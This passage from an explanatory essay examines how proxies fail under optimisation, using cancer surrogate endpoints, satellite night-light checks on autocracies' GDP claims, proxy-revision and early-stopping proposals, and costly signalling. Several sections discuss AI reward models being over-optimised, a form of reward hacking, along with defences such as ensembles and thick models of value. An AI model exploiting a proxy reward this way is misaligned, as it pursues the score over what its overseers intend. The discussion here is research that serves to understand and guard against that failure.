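In colorectal cancer, the surrogate and the outcome stayed the same, but the link between them weakened. In the older trials, patients had few other treatments once their cancer progressed. Later patients had more, so a delay in progression was a poorer guide to how long they would live. A surrogate can therefore become less reliable without anyone gaming it, and researchers need to recheck it when treatment changes.

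### Surrogates in current use

Regulators often accept surrogates without this kind of evidence. Jordan (2024), in *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints*, summarises a study of 37 surrogates that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists for trials in chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, the researchers found no published meta-analysis of how well effects on the surrogate predict effects on any clinical outcome. Where such analyses existed, few found a strong link. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined selected cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments. These appraisals also happened to involve 37 surrogates, and gave a measure of association for only six.

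A surrogate is not necessarily bad because an analysis is missing. Rahimzadeh, Li and colleagues compared surrogates directly with survival in *Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland (2001–2020)*, using the trials behind Swiss approvals. The first row below covers 194 trials, and the others cover groups of trials in patients with incurable solid tumours.

| Trials | Reduction in risk of progression or recurrence | Reduction in risk of death |
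|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 45% | 24% |
| Ovarian cancer | 45% | 13% |
| Head and neck cancer | 30% | 28% |
| Targeted drugs | 52% | 26% |
| Immune checkpoint inhibitors | 28% | 29% |

On average, the surrogate showed the correct direction of the drugs' effect but overstated its size. The overstatement varied by cancer and type of drug, so no single correction would fix it.

The comparison has two biases. Regulators had approved all these drugs, usually on trials designed around progression or recurrence, and selecting drugs by their results on these measures tends to favor those whose results were partly luck. Survival figures can also fail to show a real benefit, because patients in the comparison group may switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses.

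It is also easy to reject a valid surrogate by mistake. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* reports simulations of cancer screening trials with a valid surrogate. The effect on the surrogate was statistically significant in 76 percent of the trials, but the effect on deaths was significant in only 37 percent. A single trial that improves the surrogate and shows no clear change in deaths therefore doesn't discredit the surrogate. CAST was different because deaths clearly rose.

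### Economic growth and night-time lights

Governments often report their own economic growth, and some have strong reasons to exaggerate it. Researchers can't run a trial on governments, but they can check the reported growth against satellite images of lights at night, which a statistics office cannot alter. Brighter lights tend to go with more economic activity.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP) with growth in night-time lights measured by satellite. Martinez tested whether a 1 percent increase in lights goes with the same increase in reported GDP under different political systems, which doesn't require knowing any country's true growth. The increase in reported GDP was larger in autocracies, and Martinez estimated that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. At that rate,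 an autocracy that really grew by 2 percent would report about 2.7 percent.

A simpler comparison in an early draft supports the same conclusion. Between 1992 and 2008, lights grew by about 5 percent a year in free, partly free and unfree countries alike, according to Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP*. But reported growth differed by almost a percentage point between the free and unfree countries.

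Martinez checked many ways in which autocracies' economies may differ from others and found that they did not account for the result. Such differences could matter because lights respond less to growth in agriculture than to growth in general, and less in places that are already rich or densely populated. If more of an autocracy's growth came from farms, its GDP could rise faster than its lights suggest without any manipulation. The timing of the gap is better evidence of manipulation, because the structure of an economy is unlikely to change in step with the electoral calendar. In the draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), the gap was larger before elections and in years of low growth, when a government has more to gain from a good figure.

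*Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Berliant and Weiss, 2013) criticised the economic theory behind an earlier model that used lights to fill in missing or unreliable growth figures, and outlined an alternative that accounts for prices. Prices could matter because cheaper electricity might make a country brighter without making it much richer. The 35 percent estimate also takes democracies as its standard, so if they exaggerate too, the true overstatement is larger. Because the estimate is an average, it cannot show that a particular government lied in a particular year.

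### When the check becomes a target

Night lights are useful for checking GDP partly because governments have had little reason to manipulate them. If an international lender based loans on brightness, a government could leave street lamps on until dawn, and the lights would become less useful as a check even though the satellites worked as well as before. Kentucky's comparison test was informative for the same reason, since schools gained nothing by raising their scores on it.

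Ignoring a good independent measure wastes information, but rewarding people for their results on it may spoil it. One way around this is to use the measure to judge the proxy instead of the people. Kentucky could have used the federal test to decide when to rewrite its own test, without paying any school for its federal results. A test that only a sample of pupils take can serve this purpose without giving any school a score to try to raise.

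Some outcomes stay informative under more pressure because they are hard to fake. A drug company can choose drugs that shrink tumours without extending life, but it cannot easily report dead patients as alive. Such outcomes tend to be slow or expensive to measure, which is why people wanted a proxy.

### Changing the proxy

One way to limit the harm of a misfit is to change the proxy as conditions change, so that no feature is neglected for long. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a version of this for their model, in which a budget is divided among features. They define a feature's sensitivity as how much true utility changes when a little more of the budget goes to it. At each stage, the proxy includes the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the others stay fixed. Budget then moves from features where it adds little true utility to features where it adds more.

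Suppose true utility is the sum of happiness, beauty and friendship, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 28.

Suppose someone starts with 4 units of happiness, 3 of beauty and 2 of friendship. A little extra budget then does four times as much good spent on friendship as on happiness, so the proxy should contain friendship and happiness.

| Policy | Happiness | Beauty | Friendship | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
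| Start | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Maximise happiness + friendship, with beauty fixed | 3.32 | 3 | 3.32 | 9.64 |
| Keep changing the proxy in the same way | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 9.67 |
| Maximise happiness + friendship, with beauty free to fall | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 | 7.51 |

The last row shows how much the outcome depends on keeping the omitted feature fixed. Neth objects that keeping it fixed may be impossible if nobody can measure it. The method also requires knowing every feature's effect on true utility in every state, and someone with that knowledge would have little need for a proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee that the process reaches the best state also depends on the Compactness assumption, which Neth rejects as too strong.

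A rough version requires less information. A hospital board can often tell that follow-up care is suffering most, and add it to the targets, without knowing the exact value of an appointment. This version lacks the guarantee, and the board still has to know that follow-up care is a problem.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's more modest proposal, "chill optimization", is to pursue the best available proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. In Neth's happiness and beauty example, someone who began with 3 units of each and stopped at the first sign of decline would be no worse off than at the start. If they learned of the decline one stage late, true utility would already have fallen from 6 to 5.17.

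Besides delay, Neth points out that when a good depends on things nobody measures, it can be hard to tell even whether it is improving or getting worse. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while pursuing the proxy still helps. CAST's safety board could tell that the drugs were to blame because the trial had a placebo group. A minister who introduces a target in every hospital at once has no comparison group, but could create one by introducing it in half of them first.

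Stopping also helps less when the damage is lasting. A bank can withdraw a sales target in a day, but German foresters could not quickly restore the soil that their spruce had depleted. A strict stopping rule would also end some useful things too soon, because they get worse before they get better, as with the violin student's first two years. The early-stopping rule for AI training works without observing the true reward, but it requires a limit on how far that reward differs from the proxy.

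### Using several proxies

A regulator can also use several proxies at once and require good results on all of them. Neth mentions that AI researchers do this with ensembles, or groups of reward models, and cites work by Coste and colleagues (2023) finding that ensembles help reduce over-optimisation. A developer can, for example, give each response the lowest score it gets from any model in the group. A bad response then does well only if every model scores it too highly.

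How much this helps depends on whether the proxies share the same errors. In the earlier example of trials of 1,000 exercise programmes, good and error had equal variance, and a programme's expected good was half its score. The health service could instead average several trials of each programme. The table gives the expected good as a share of the average score, first when the errors are independent, and then when half of each trial's error variance comes from a fault that all the trials share.

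| Trials averaged | Independent errors | Half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 62% |
| 100 | 99% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% |

When trials share a fault, four of them provide most of the benefit that any number could. If every trial overrates programmes that people enjoy, running more trials will only make the health service more confident in the same error.

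The same thing happens when every proxy omits the same feature. A hospital with ten targets for waiting times and none for follow-up care still gains by cancelling follow-up appointments. Neth therefore concludes that using a set of proxies cannot completely solve the problem. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons are similarly likely to share any bias in those comparisons. Adding one measure from a different source, as CAST did by counting deaths, is better than adding many from the same source.

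### Periodic review and local standards

People can also limit a measure's harm by periodically reviewing the target against the fuller value it stands for, as Nguyen's careful step-counter wearer does. This helps only if they have not already begun to judge that value by the score.

Drug regulators have a formal version of the review. The FDA accepts complete response in breast cancer as grounds for "accelerated" approval, but requires evidence of longer-term benefit before it grants full approval. Patients get promising drugs sooner, and the surrogate has only a temporary role. But *Uncertain magnitude of benefit* cites a review in which only 14 percent of cancer drug approvals based on surrogates later demonstrated longer survival. Some of the other drugs may work, since trials can miss a real benefit, but doctors have been prescribing them without knowing whether they do. RAPS's *Researchers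 concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of 385 US cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025, which found that approvals have been shifting from survival and progression towards response rates.

Nguyen's value federalism would use common metrics only for the goods that need them. A national health service might count deaths the same way everywhere but let each ward decide what good conversation with patients involves.

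To apply this idea, someone has to know which goods vary from place to place, and people with power may disagree about that for selfish reasons. Local standards are also harder for outsiders to check, as French peasants found when their lord chose the baskets. The idea is still a philosophical proposal. The nearest evidence is the experiment in which managers who could adapt their measures were less prone to surrogation, but that experiment concerned one firm's strategy, not a division of powers. Cancer trials offer a different kind of support. The gap between progression and survival varies so much between cancers that a regulator applying one standard to all of them will probably be too lenient in some cases or too strict in others.

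### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to change what institutions and AI systems record in the first place. They describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection is represented as engagement on a social media platform, then as daily active users in the company's reports, and finally as quarterly revenue in the market, with each step leaving out more of what the person wanted.

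Edelman and colleagues blame such misfits on two common ways of representing values. A list of preferences records that someone chose A over B but not why, so an hour of compulsive scrolling looks the same as an hour with friends. Written principles can include reasons, but they don't specify what a value is or how values relate to each other. Thick models of value would add that structure. A model might record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or wants good health in order to be present for their children. Edelman and colleagues hope that such models would separate lasting values from impulses and addictions, represent shared values, and apply to unforeseen situations.

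In one example from Edelman and colleagues, an AI assistant learns that a user who asks about health wants "vitality and joy", not the longest possible life. A step counter could not make that distinction. Edelman and colleagues point to some early working examples but describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, so it is too early to say whether thick models would still work when people have money or power to gain from a particular result.

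There are reasons to doubt that a richer model would help. Neth's dilemma applies here too, because a model rich enough to capture everything that matters may be impossible to write down. Nguyen's argument about scale also applies, because a large institution may strip out the added detail for the same reasons that officials preferred to measure land in acres rather than hides.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a value and what counts as an addiction. Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which limits what can be a sentence without dictating what anyone says. But a heavy gambler who calls gambling a way of life might not accept the limits their approach sets. The researchers' best reply is that existing methods already make such judgements, for instance when economists exclude choices made under addiction, and that it is better to make them openly.

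### What keeps a proxy informative

Some proxies last a long time under heavy pressure. John and colleagues explain this partly by the difficulty of faking them, though difficulty alone is not enough. The signal must be harder to produce for those who lack the quality it indicates.

Suppose winning a mate is worth 10 to a peacock, and each unit of plumage costs a healthy male 1 and a sickly male 3. If peahens accept males with 5 units, a healthy male gains 10 − 5 = 5 by growing them. A sickly male would lose 15 − 10 = 5, so he does better not to try. In general, the required display s separates the two when

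V ÷ (cost per unit for a sickly male) < s < V ÷ (cost per unit for a healthy male),

where V is the value of winning. Here any requirement between 3.3 and 10 units works.

If the prize rises to 40, a sickly male gains 25 by growing 5 units, so the display no longer shows who is healthy unless peahens demand more than 13.3 units. This helps explain why a measure can work well for years and then fail when someone attaches a large reward to it. Keystrokes never had this protection, because a poor typist could tap one key as easily as a good one.

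A proxy also tends to last longer when its failure harms the regulator. A peahen that chooses by a misleading signal will have weaker offspring, so over generations natural selection selects against her preference. A firm that keeps paying for useless keystrokes may lose its customers to a competitor.

This pressure works only if the regulator feels the loss soon enough and can tell what caused it. The doctors who prescribed encainide did not bear its risks and could not tell which deaths it had caused. In Scott's account, the loss of timber came too late for the foresters who had planted the first spruce to correct their mistake. A ruler who gains from exaggerated growth figures has little reason to correct them, at least until he has to plan a budget.
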